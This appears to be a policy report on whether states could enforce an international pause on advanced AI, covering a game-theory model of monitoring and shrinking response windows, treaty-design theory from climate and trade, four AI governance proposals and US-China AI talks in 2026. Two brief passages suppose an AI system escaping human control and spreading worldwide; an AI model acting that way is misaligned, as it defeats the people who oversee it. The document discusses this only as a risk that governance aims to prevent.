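Gan's T, C, R and S mean the same as in the earlier sections. Each country values survival at 1 and full control over the outcome at another 4. If both pause or both race, each expects half the control, worth 2. If only one races and the other does not respond in time, the racing country gets full control, worth 4. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both do.

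| Payoff | Chance of survival × value of surviving − cost | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T (cheating on a complying rival) | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| C (both comply) | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| R (both race) | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| S (complying while the rival cheats) | 0.8 × (1 + 0) − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gains C − R = 1.5 from mutual restraint, of which 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from the money it saves.

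### Enough monitoring to deter, at a price both will pay

The two governments first agree on a level of monitoring, m, which is the average number of times a month that it would expose an ongoing breach. Monitoring costs each country 27 × m. If m is 0.05, monitoring takes 20 months on average to expose a breach and costs each country 1.35.

Each then decides whether to comply. If monitoring exposes a cheat within the response window, w, the other side restarts its own programme and both get R. A cheat that escapes exposure for that long gets T. The chance of escaping is e^(−mw), so a country complies if

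C ≥ R + e^(−mw) × (T − R).

Solving for m gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

m ≥ ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w = ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ÷ w ≈ 0.383 ÷ w.

There is also an upper limit on m, because no country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. So 27m can be at most 1.5, and m at most 0.0556. Some value of m satisfies both conditions only if w is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556, or about 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window. An agreement is "supportable" if the actual window is at least that long.

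At the start of the pause, the weaker country would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, so w is 12. An m of 0.032 is enough to deter cheating, and it lowers each country's payoff by 0.86. Monitoring at that level would have only a 32 per cent chance of exposing cheating in time. It still deters because a country whose cheating fails drops from 2.5 to 1.0, while one that succeeds gains only 0.7. A government that valued control more highly than Gan assumes might cheat anyway, and it would succeed about two times in three. Catching 90 per cent of cheating in time would require an m of 0.19, which would lower each country's payoff by about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth to it.

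### Why the response window shrinks

The follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, because 81 per cent of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes. The follower then depends on its own research, which needs compute.

In the model, compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. Doubling the pace of research takes four times the compute, so each side's capacity for research doubles every year. Their AI systems don't change during the pause, but a secret programme that begins later has more chips and so takes less time to catch up.

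| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Least m that deters | Cost to each country (limit 1.5) | Supportable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 | No |

The window reaches 6.89 months in month 18.9. Governments could still deter cheating after that, but the burden of monitoring would outweigh what they gain from the pause. The gap between the two countries' systems would be the same as on the first day, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the danger, whereas the declining state in Powell's model can see its rival growing stronger.

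A fixed deadline for detecting breaches would also go out of date. Detecting a breach ten months after it begins is soon enough if it begins at the start of the pause, but too late if it begins in month 12, when the follower needs only 8.61 months.

The end date depends heavily on the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last supportable month |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
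| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

The figure of 31.8 months depends on Gan's assumption that the pause lasts 36 months. A state that began cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the scheduled restart, so the game no longer applies. In a longer pause, the same equations would give a limit of about month 37, still well short of Plan A's 60 months.

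In the last row, the follower has to match the leader's safety research for as long as both comply. Gan estimates from a simulation that this would cut the risk of catastrophe under mutual restraint by about a third, from 10 to 6.8 per cent in the game. C rises from 2.5 to 2.6, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile, and the critical window falls to 5.44 months. Inspectors would have to check the research too, but the requirement still prolongs the agreement if it raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 per cent. That seems achievable if the same inspectors can check both the pause and the research.

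### When the rivals are closer to equal

The follower in the main example is weak, doing its own research only as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow, so it relies on the leader's ideas. A follower that does more of its own research catches up sooner and benefits more from growth in compute.

If neither country is ahead, one that cheats takes the lead on the first day, so it needs no time to catch up. Gan instead asks how big a lead would be decisive, measured in months of full-speed progress.

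| Relation between the two countries | Window at the start (months) | Last supportable month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main example | 12.0 | 18.9 |
| Six months apart, 41 per cent of the follower's early progress borrowed | 7.6 | 2.5 |
| Six months apart, equal compute, nothing borrowed | 4.4 | Never supportable |
| Equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | 6.0 | Never supportable |
| Equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.0 | 12.4 |
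| Equal, and an 18-month lead is decisive | 18.0 | 22.8 |

With equal compute, deterring a follower that is six months behind takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. But halving the cost of monitoring shortens the critical window to 3.45 months, which allows an agreement that could not otherwise begin. Lower monitoring costs are therefore most valuable when the two powers are nearly equal.

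The last supportable month also depends on the expected result of a race, falling from 18.9 to 10.8 if the leader expects to end up with 55 per cent of the control instead of half. The follower's share under the agreement is then smaller too, but the prize for successful cheating is unchanged, so the follower is more tempted to cheat.

Plan A would make the United States and China more equal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique from July 2026, uses the plan's figures to compare their shares of the world's compute. The United States has 80 per cent and China 8 per cent before the agreement, but by 2040 the shares are 35 and 20 per cent. China also catches up in algorithms, because companies have to publish theirs. A more equal division gives China a stronger reason to join, but in Gan's model it also leaves both countries less time to respond to a breach.

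### Numbers that nobody has measured

Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because the model's inputs are illustrative values and judgements. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control, and treats the other payoffs and the cost of monitoring as illustrative too. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

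A higher estimate of the danger can make the pause impossible to enforce at first. The 40 per cent risk in the payoffs is meant to represent what governments believe, but in Gan's simulation of the scenario a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time. At that risk, a leader that discovered a breach would rather stay paused than join a race, so S is above R and the game becomes chicken. The leader's threat to restart isn't believable, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. After about six months of safety research, the danger of a race has fallen enough for the threat to work. Under this higher estimate, the agreement is supportable only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

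If a race carries a risk of 28 per cent, the threat is believable from the start, but mutual restraint is worth less. The agreement is supportable for only the first few days, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. A pause works in this model only if governments fear a race enough to accept the burden of avoiding one, but not so much that they would let a cheat win rather than race.

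Plan A relies on a harsher threat than restarting. Each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because its rival would destroy its data centres in return, and possibly its chip factories and robots. That objection seems right. Gan's threat to restart is more credible because a government gives up much less by restarting its own programme.

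Gan also assumes that every alarm is true and public. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique of Plan A, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, while experts might disagree about whether a country had begun a dangerous AI project. A government that waited for them to agree would use up part of its response window.

The cost of monitoring in the model covers only resources and leaves out the risk that inspectors learn military secrets, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. In Gan's example, an agreement can't begin if monitoring costs more than 47 per unit. If either country considered the loss of secrecy as bad as an extra 20 per unit, about three-quarters of the resource cost, there would be no agreement.

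Even when both conditions hold, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. If each government expects the other to cheat, both will race despite the monitoring they have paid for. The model therefore shows when a pause is possible but does not predict whether governments would choose one.

The most questionable assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. Suppose the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader does nothing for 36 months. In Gan's simulation, the follower overtakes the leader's paused systems, but the leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. This is because the follower can no longer borrow ideas once it is ahead, and its own research is only 13 per cent as fast as the leader's. Overtaking is decisive only if the follower can exploit a temporary lead, for example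 by disabling the leader's data centres. If only finishing first matters, the follower has much less reason to cheat in the main example.

### Slowing or stopping the growth of compute

Governments can also influence how fast compute grows. Gan assumes it quadruples every year, but Forethought quotes figures that put expected growth under Plan A at only 26 to 100 per cent a year from 2034 to 2040. At those rates, with the same initial 12-month window and a long enough pause, the agreement would remain supportable under Gan's equations until somewhere between month 35 and month 100. Plan A's 60 months fall within that range, so the model does not rule out the plan on its own terms.

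Two other differences make the outlook worse. Gan's pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, while Plan A's begins at a higher level, where a secret programme could probably advance faster. Compute may also matter more than Gan assumes. In Gan's model, ten times the compute makes research about three times as fast. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* estimates that a tenfold cut in compute would slow the final surge in AI capabilities by a factor of six (80 per cent range: 3.5 to 8).

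It also matters whether a cheating government can use the new chips. Under Plan A they would go to audited data centres, so a secret project running on the hidden 1.5 per cent would not get faster as the total grew. The shrinking window is mainly a problem if a government can deceive the auditors or openly seize the data centres. An open seizure would be obvious, so all that would matter is how quickly the other side could respond.

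A cap on training alone would not stop the window from shrinking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and track chips. If the number of chips kept growing, a country that broke the limit in the fifth year could advance much faster than one that broke it in the first.

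Forethought suggests banning new data centres and chip factories instead, and letting software improve slowly. If compute stopped growing, the window in Gan's model would stay the same length unless better software shortened it, and software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but would start by limiting hardware because governments can add chips later and would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already have. That is a good argument, particularly while nobody knows how well monitoring will work. The AI Futures Project accepts that Plan A would be easier to enforce if it limited compute instead of algorithms.

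### Review dates and the length of a pause

Some of Gan's conclusions don't depend on the exact numbers. In every variant that starts with a response window, the window shrinks whenever a potential cheat has access to a growing stock of compute. Cheaper monitoring and a faster restart always help. But changing the numbers can move the end date by years or rule out an agreement from the start.

Governments would therefore do better to schedule reviews by compute growth, for instance each time the stock of compute doubles, than by the calendar. At each review they could re-estimate the catch-up time and shorten the deadline for detecting and responding to a breach. If they could not meet the new deadline by means both accepted, they would need to cap compute or agree on an orderly restart of development.

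A pause shorter than the catch-up time needs no monitoring to keep the follower from overtaking. In Gan's main example, an 11-month pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up. The governments could then renew it for about eight months, because the catch-up time would have fallen to just under nine months. Before renewal, inspectors would have to confirm that neither side had used the first pause to get ahead. The follower would need separate protection, because a leader that cheats extends its lead from the first day, and the 12 months the example gives the follower to respond are only an assumption.

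## Getting states to join and stay: the design of agreements

Gan's model has only two players. When more states share a danger, each can also stay outside an agreement and benefit from the restraint of those that sign. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett studied how many states would join a treaty that nobody can enforce, and concluded that such treaties can do little.

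### Why only three of ten states sign

Suppose again that ten equal states share a danger. Each state that holds back now gives up 2.5, and its restraint still brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. The states that sign a treaty decide together whether to hold back, and do so only if they gain as a group. Two signatories would each get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, so they would not hold back. Three would each get 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, so they would hold back, and the seven outsiders would get 3 each.

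None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then stop and it would get 0. No outsider wants to join, because a fourth member would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, half of what it gets outside. Economists call these two conditions internal and external stability. According to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026), models of this kind typically predict two or three members unless the treaty offers some further incentive. In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) give an example with both numbers doubled, in which three countries sign no matter how many countries there are in the world.

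The table shows what happens at other costs.

| Cost of restraint | States that sign | Total gain if all ten held back | Total gain under the treaty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 2 | 85 | 17 |
| 2.5 | 3 | 75 | 22.5 |
| 6.5 | 7 | 35 | 24.5 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

An agreement attracts every state only when there is almost nothing to gain from cooperating. Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* calls it a depressing result that cooperation is often hardest where it would achieve the most.

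Repeated dealings can sustain cooperation between two states, but Barrett argues that they do so less reliably among three or more. After a breach, the remaining members may do better by renegotiating with the offender than by imposing a punishment that also hurts them. If the offender expects this, the threat of punishment doesn't deter it. Two states can sustain full cooperation even when they are free to renegotiate, which is a good reason to build an AI agreement around the United States and China and add other countries later.

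Even an agreement between two states may fail if they differ too much in size. In the emissions model of *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022), a country joins only if the other members' combined population is no more than twice its own. A country with less than half its partner's population would therefore refuse a two-country treaty. China has slightly less than half the American data-centre capacity, so it would prefer to let the United States hold back alone if capacity were the right measure of size, whereas the United States would stay out if the measure were population. The model was not built for AI, but it suggests that an agreement with equal limits may not attract states of very different sizes.

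### What Montreal had that Kyoto lacked

The terms of a treaty can change these incentives. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, barred its members from trading in those chemicals with non-members. In the earlier example of ten states with a restraint cost of 2.5, suppose that trade with each other state is worth 0.6 and that members stop trading with outsiders.

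| Other states already in | Payoff from joining | Payoff from staying out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.5 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| 6 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 9 | 12.9 | 9.0 |

Once six states have joined, each remaining state gains by joining too. With fewer than six members, each state would rather stay out. Negotiators can get past this early stage with an entry threshold, a clause that brings the treaty into force only when enough states have ratified it. With a threshold of seven, the first states to sign risk nothing while they wait for others. Barrett and Dannenberg credit Montreal's negotiators with a threshold of this kind. The trade must also be worth at least about 0.17 per partner, because otherwise a state would stay out even if the other nine had joined.

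Barrett and Dannenberg tested such a link on students in groups of five. Players could contribute to a common fund, and a group could vote to make the gains from a game resembling trade depend on contributing. In the version with small trade gains, contributing was worthwhile only if the other four players also contributed. When one vote could create the link, all 20 groups tried it, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. When the link required four votes and its supporters had to contribute, three-quarters of the groups tried it and succeeded. Groups that failed rarely recovered. The entry threshold made groups slower to try the link but protected them from the worst result.

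A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders may not believe the threat of one. Barrett thinks Montreal's threat was credible because of "trade leakage". If members had stopped making the chemicals but kept trading with outsiders, production would have moved abroad and undone their work, so they had their own reason to cut off trade. The threat also helped with compliance. When Russia warned that it would not meet its obligations, the other members hinted at trade restrictions, and the hint worked.

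Rich members also paid poor ones to cover the cost of complying. These payments made the threat of sanctions fairer, but Barrett's research suggests that payments achieve almost nothing by themselves. Suppose the three signatories in the first example pay a fourth state 1.5 to join, at 0.5 each. Each payer then gets 4 − 2.5 − 0.5 = 1. But if one payer left, the other three members would still find restraint worthwhile, and the state that left would get 3 instead of 1. Payments therefore bring in new members only if something else keeps the payers from leaving.

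The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set limits on greenhouse gas emissions, had no comparable trade ban. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett argues that a climate treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply, and require large cuts, and that Kyoto did none of these. The United States refused to ratify. China and India joined because the treaty did not require them to cut emissions, and Russia joined because its limit was far above its actual emissions. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 30 per cent above that target, and it later withdrew. Kyoto had an entry threshold, but it made little difference because states had no more reason to join once the treaty was in force than before.

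Barrett's example of a treaty that does deter breaches comes from trade. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) ruled against them. The European Union prepared legal counter-tariffs on goods such as Florida citrus, timed to begin less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the counter-tariffs were due to start.

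Montreal also addressed an easier problem than Kyoto. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, points out that for some countries, including the United States, protecting the ozone layer was worthwhile even if nobody else did, so they did not need a trade ban to make them act. The ban probably mattered more for countries with less at stake, and Barrett and Dannenberg cite a study finding that early ratification by some countries led others to follow. Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from the Montreal Protocol*, attribute the treaty's success to equity, flexibility and accountability. The payments and repeated renegotiations fit that explanation, but Barrett's calculation suggests that equity would not have been enough without sanctions.

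States would need less persuasion if they knew exactly where disaster began, since each could see that a small further step might ruin it. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a game designed by Barrett and Dannenberg in which players had to put enough chips in a pot to avert a catastrophe, without knowing exactly how many were enough. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* combines results from such experiments with its own and suggests that groups start to cooperate reliably only when the uncertainty falls to somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent of the threshold. Nobody can locate a danger point for AI training that precisely. Governments can agree on a limit anyway, but each will be tempted to think that slightly exceeding it is safe.

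### Whether high compliance means anything

Almost every country has joined the 1992 United Nations climate convention, and Barrett describes compliance with it as perfect, but the convention does not require any country to reduce emissions.

This pattern worried Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996) was their response to what they called the managerial school, which included the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes. The school had found that states generally comply with treaties even though they are rarely punished for breaking them. It blamed most breaches on vague wording, governments' limited capacity, or social and economic changes beyond their control. It recommended technical help, better ways to settle disputes and more openness about what each party was doing.

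Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to that of a school board member who hears few mistakes at concerts after a cut in rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. States also choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to avoid those they expect to break. A good compliance record may therefore show only that the promises were shallow, requiring little that states would not have done anyway.

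Their model shows why deeper promises need stronger enforcement. Two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent and agree to cut them. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty as the cuts get deeper.

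Cold War arms control fits the argument fairly well. SALT I froze the number of American land-based missile launchers when the United States was not building any, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. SALT II would have let the superpowers' nuclear arsenals grow by 50 to 70 per cent. The interwar naval treaties required much more, and their parties broke them much more often. Trade rules became deeper and easier to enforce in the 1990s, when the new WTO ended the losing side's power to veto rulings.

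The managerial school replies that punishment is expensive, falls mostly on weak countries, and can set off a cycle of retaliation that does more harm than the breach. Openness can deter cheating by itself, since a state gains less from a breach that others will discover. Downs and colleagues concede that security may differ from other fields, and that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A shallow treaty might encourage such changes and become deeper later. The Montreal Protocol became stricter over the years, but pollution in the Mediterranean got worse despite a cleanup agreement, which had no enforcement.

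Both sides cite the case of oil tankers as evidence for their view. From 1954 to 1978 governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and ships exceeded the limit by three to thirty times. Negotiators then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil. Almost every owner complied. Managerialists stress that an inspector can check a tank much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues stress that a port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its owner about $20,000 a day. The rule probably needed both easy inspection and the threat of detention.

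An AI agreement could copy this design by allowing chip sales only to data centres that have already installed agreed monitoring equipment. It should also avoid setting limits that states would meet anyway. If the United States and China agreed not to train systems larger than either planned to build in the next three years, their perfect compliance during that time would not show whether they would still comply once the limit constrained them.

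### Matching the design to the problem

In *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (2001), Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal tried to explain the terms of agreements more generally. They assumed that states choose terms to solve the particular problem they face, and made predictions about five features of agreements.

| Feature | What states should choose |
| --- | --- |
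| Membership | Fewer members if cheating is the main danger or intentions are unclear; more if the gains are hard to divide |
| Scope | More issues if there are many members, the gains are hard to divide, or cheating is tempting |
| Centralisation | A stronger common body if states cannot observe one another, know little about the problem, are numerous, or are tempted to cheat |
| Control | Less say for each state as numbers grow; more for those that contribute most; tighter control by members if the future is uncertain |
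| Flexibility | More if conditions may change or the gains are hard to divide; less if there are many members |

Adding issues to an agreement lets members compensate a state that loses on one of them. A short-term or adjustable agreement makes unfavourable terms less permanent, which should reduce the haggling that Fearon described. Renegotiation takes more effort with 150 members than with five, so large groups should want less of it.

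The predictions can conflict. Limits on AI training create a strong temptation to cheat, which favours a small membership, but the gains from those limits are hard to divide, which favours a larger one. The theory does not specify which should prevail. One solution is to let a few states accept the limits and others join the arrangements for sharing the benefits.

Koremenos later tested these ideas in *The Continent of International Law* (2016), using 234 agreements chosen at random from the United Nations treaty collection. The sample covered economics, the environment, human rights and security. About half the agreements had provisions for settling disputes, and these were more common where states had reason to cheat or faced uncertainty. This is good evidence that states adapt terms to the problem when a deal is possible. It is much weaker evidence that clever terms can make a deal possible,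 because the sample includes only agreements that governments managed to conclude.

The main objection is that powerful states choose designs for their own advantage. In *Ruling the World* (2000), the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued that such states can "go it alone" and so remove the status quo as an option for others. Suppose a country gets a benefit of 5 before a trade bloc exists, 2 if it stays outside the new bloc, and 4 if it joins. It will join voluntarily and be worse off than before. Gruber thought Mexico was in this position after the United States and Canada signed a free trade agreement in 1988. Mexico soon sought a deal too, which became the North American Free Trade Agreement, although in Gruber's account it would have preferred that the 1988 agreement had never been made.

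Gruber's argument is compatible with rational design, since the bloc's founders still choose terms that serve them. But it means that wide membership is poor evidence that an agreement benefits all its members. Judging that requires comparing what members get with what they had before the agreement existed, which is hard to do for most treaties.

### Controlling a danger or insuring against it

Most regimes try to control what states do. Keohane pointed out that states can also insure one another against events they cannot prevent. The International Energy Agency, for example, requires its members to share oil in an emergency under rules it administers. Sharing makes sense if exporters cut off some importers and not others, as Arab producers did in 1973 when they singled out the United States and the Netherlands.

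Keohane considered insurance second-best, because preventing a flood is better than sharing the damage. But insurance requires less power than prevention. To control a danger, a coalition must be strong enough to regulate the whole field and have enough reason to do so. The oil importers could not stop exporters from imposing an embargo, but they could agree to share the oil they had.

Insurance works only if disaster strikes members separately. Suppose ten states agree to share the cost of accidents, and an accident costs each state it hits 100. If one state has an accident, each of the ten pays 10, which is much easier to bear than a sudden loss of 100. But if the same accident hits all ten, each still loses 100, because there is no unaffected state to share the cost.

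Jervis suggested an exception to Keohane's argument, for rivals that fear falling behind one another. Suppose a disaster would cost one of two rivals 40 and spare the other. They could agree in advance to bear 20 each, so that the disaster would not change the balance between them. They might want such an agreement even against a catastrophe that could hurt them both, because neither knows who would suffer more. Keohane accepted the point but doubted that the luckier state would pay. It would have to give 20 to its rival just after the rival had been weakened, when it would gain most by refusing.

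Governments could insure one another against some AI accidents. If an AI-assisted attack shut down one country's hospitals, others could lend it experts and computing capacity. Insurance would be useless against a system that escaped human control and spread worldwide, and only a control regime would help. Such a regime requires a coalition powerful enough to regulate advanced AI, which would probably have to include both the United States and China.

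### Four proposals for AI

International organisations have many AI projects but no central authority. Tallberg and colleagues count 166 AI governance initiatives by international organisations from 2015 to 2021, compared with 154 by national authorities. A central body would avoid duplication and have more influence. But Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, warn that it could be slow to create and hard to reform. In trade talks in 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on a 26 per cent tariff cut, while in the Uruguay Round, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on 38 per cent. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be especially slow because states differ so much in what they have at stake and what they know. They also think a central body would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership.

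A club could reward members with access to technology. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposed that the United States and its allies regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits with countries that do the same, and prevent outsiders from undercutting them. In the ten-state example, a state that holds back gives up 2.5 and gains 1 from its own restraint, so it will join whatever the others do if access is worth more than 1.5 to it. Countries that can't make advanced chips or models have the most reason to join, but they would leave once they had alternatives. Kimi K3.1 Pro is only about three months behind the best proprietary models, so access to those models may not be a strong enough incentive.

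Access to chips is worth more, but a country that leaves the club keeps the chips it has bought. The club would have a stronger hold over members that rented computing power, because it could cut them off at any time. That risk would make some countries reluctant to rent. China would probably stay out unless it helped to write the rules, and it might build a rival club. A country choosing between the two could then be in the position Gruber described, better off in either club than outside both, but worse off than before either club existed.

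An inspectorate would offer states assurance about each other's AI projects more than access to technology. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI projects, with authority to inspect systems and require audits. Most countries have no such projects, so they would give up almost nothing by joining, and many would welcome information about the countries that do. But an agency with 150 members would achieve little if the two leading powers stayed out or exempted themselves.

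Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and receive help with civilian nuclear technology, while the recognised nuclear powers face far fewer demands. This makes nuclear inspections a misleading comparison, because an AI inspectorate would have to look most closely at its most powerful members. They would join if each wanted to check on the others more than it wanted to hide its own work, and they might leave if inspectors found something embarrassing or seemed to be spying. Giving them more say in running the agency would help, as rational design theorists would expect, but other members might then doubt its independence.

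*Multinational AGI Consortium* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes that states build advanced AI together in a single international laboratory and ban its development everywhere else. Countries that are behind in AI would be eager to join. The leader would give up its advantage, so it would join only if it feared the race or expected to lose its lead anyway. Keohane's warning about research sharing applies here, because the scheme depends on the states with the least to gain from it.

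The danger of departures would be greatest just after a breakthrough. A member could withdraw with scientists who understood the result, and the other members could not take that knowledge back. The laboratory could limit this risk by keeping the model's weights in one place and dividing knowledge among teams, but that would slow the research and make members more suspicious of whoever ran the laboratory. A laboratory that worked only on safety would be easier to start, though it would not stop anyone from racing to build advanced AI. Members could publish most of its results, so a state would gain little by leaving.

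The most restrictive of the four is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the danger of AI escaping human control. Besides limiting training and tracking chips, it would restrict some research. The United States and China would join if both feared losing control of AI more than they valued winning the race to develop it. Smaller countries would have less influence over the outcome and be more tempted to leave the burden to the two powers, but most would give up little by joining, since few could train the systems the treaty would restrict.

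Montreal's solution of restricting trade with non-members could work well against these outsiders. If members stopped large training runs, developers might move to countries that had not signed, just as production of ozone-destroying chemicals might have moved. Members would therefore have their own reason to refuse to sell chips to non-members, which would make the threat to do so believable. The restriction would need the support of the main chip-producing countries, so the treaty should not take effect until they, the United States and China have all joined. This condition would also protect the United States and China from having to stop first.

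Sanctions would be much less effective at keeping the two powers in the treaty. Either might leave because a new government doubted the danger, because it suspected cheating, or because it thought it could win quickly with its existing chips. Treaties usually require notice of withdrawal, often a year. The Paris climate agreement's rules delayed the withdrawal that President Trump announced in June 2017 until November 2020. But a notice period would protect the other side only if inspections continued and the departing state kept its training halted until the period ended. The treaty could require a departing state to keep its chips in monitored sites until then, though a government determined to race might ignore that requirement too.

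## What states had agreed on AI by December 2026

By early December 2026 no state had accepted a limit on AI training, so none had yet faced a decision about whether to abandon one. The United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. According to the United States, they had also agreed that humans must take part in major military decisions. Other governments had already written rules for AI, notably the European Union's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty, both from 2024, but neither set a limit on development. The theories differ on what rivals should agree to first, so even this short record partly tests them.

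### From Geneva to Beijing

American and Chinese officials had held one earlier round of talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China valued the talks as one way to steady the relationship, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks.

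President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet of 17 May, lists 200 Boeing aircraft and renewed sales of American beef but does not mention AI. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Despite this omission from the fact sheet, the two governments were planning by July to hold AI talks in September, the first under Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

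### The dialogue and the incident channel

The talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade consultations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on setting up the channel.

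Xi then paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published a list of results. In Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), AI is the seventh of eight items. The two sides would establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, hold the next exchange in November, and set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), contains nearly the same promises but adds that the leaders agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", a term the Chinese list does not use.

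Both lists leave out how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would sit at each end. Unless the two governments agree on what must be reported, neither can accuse the other of failing to report it. The channel is therefore not yet a regime by Keohane's test, which requires rules specific enough that others can identify a violation.

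Neither list limits AI development, and Trump made clear that this was deliberate. He told reporters after the summit that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He also did not want to open American work to China, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at a year or more, but by the public record China's best open-weight model was only about three months behind. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue must not be allowed to "drift toward global governance".

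Trump's belief that the United States was ahead may have both helped and limited the talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP that it gave Trump more room to approve them. But it may also have left him with little reason to make concessions.

### Shenzhen and human control of military decisions

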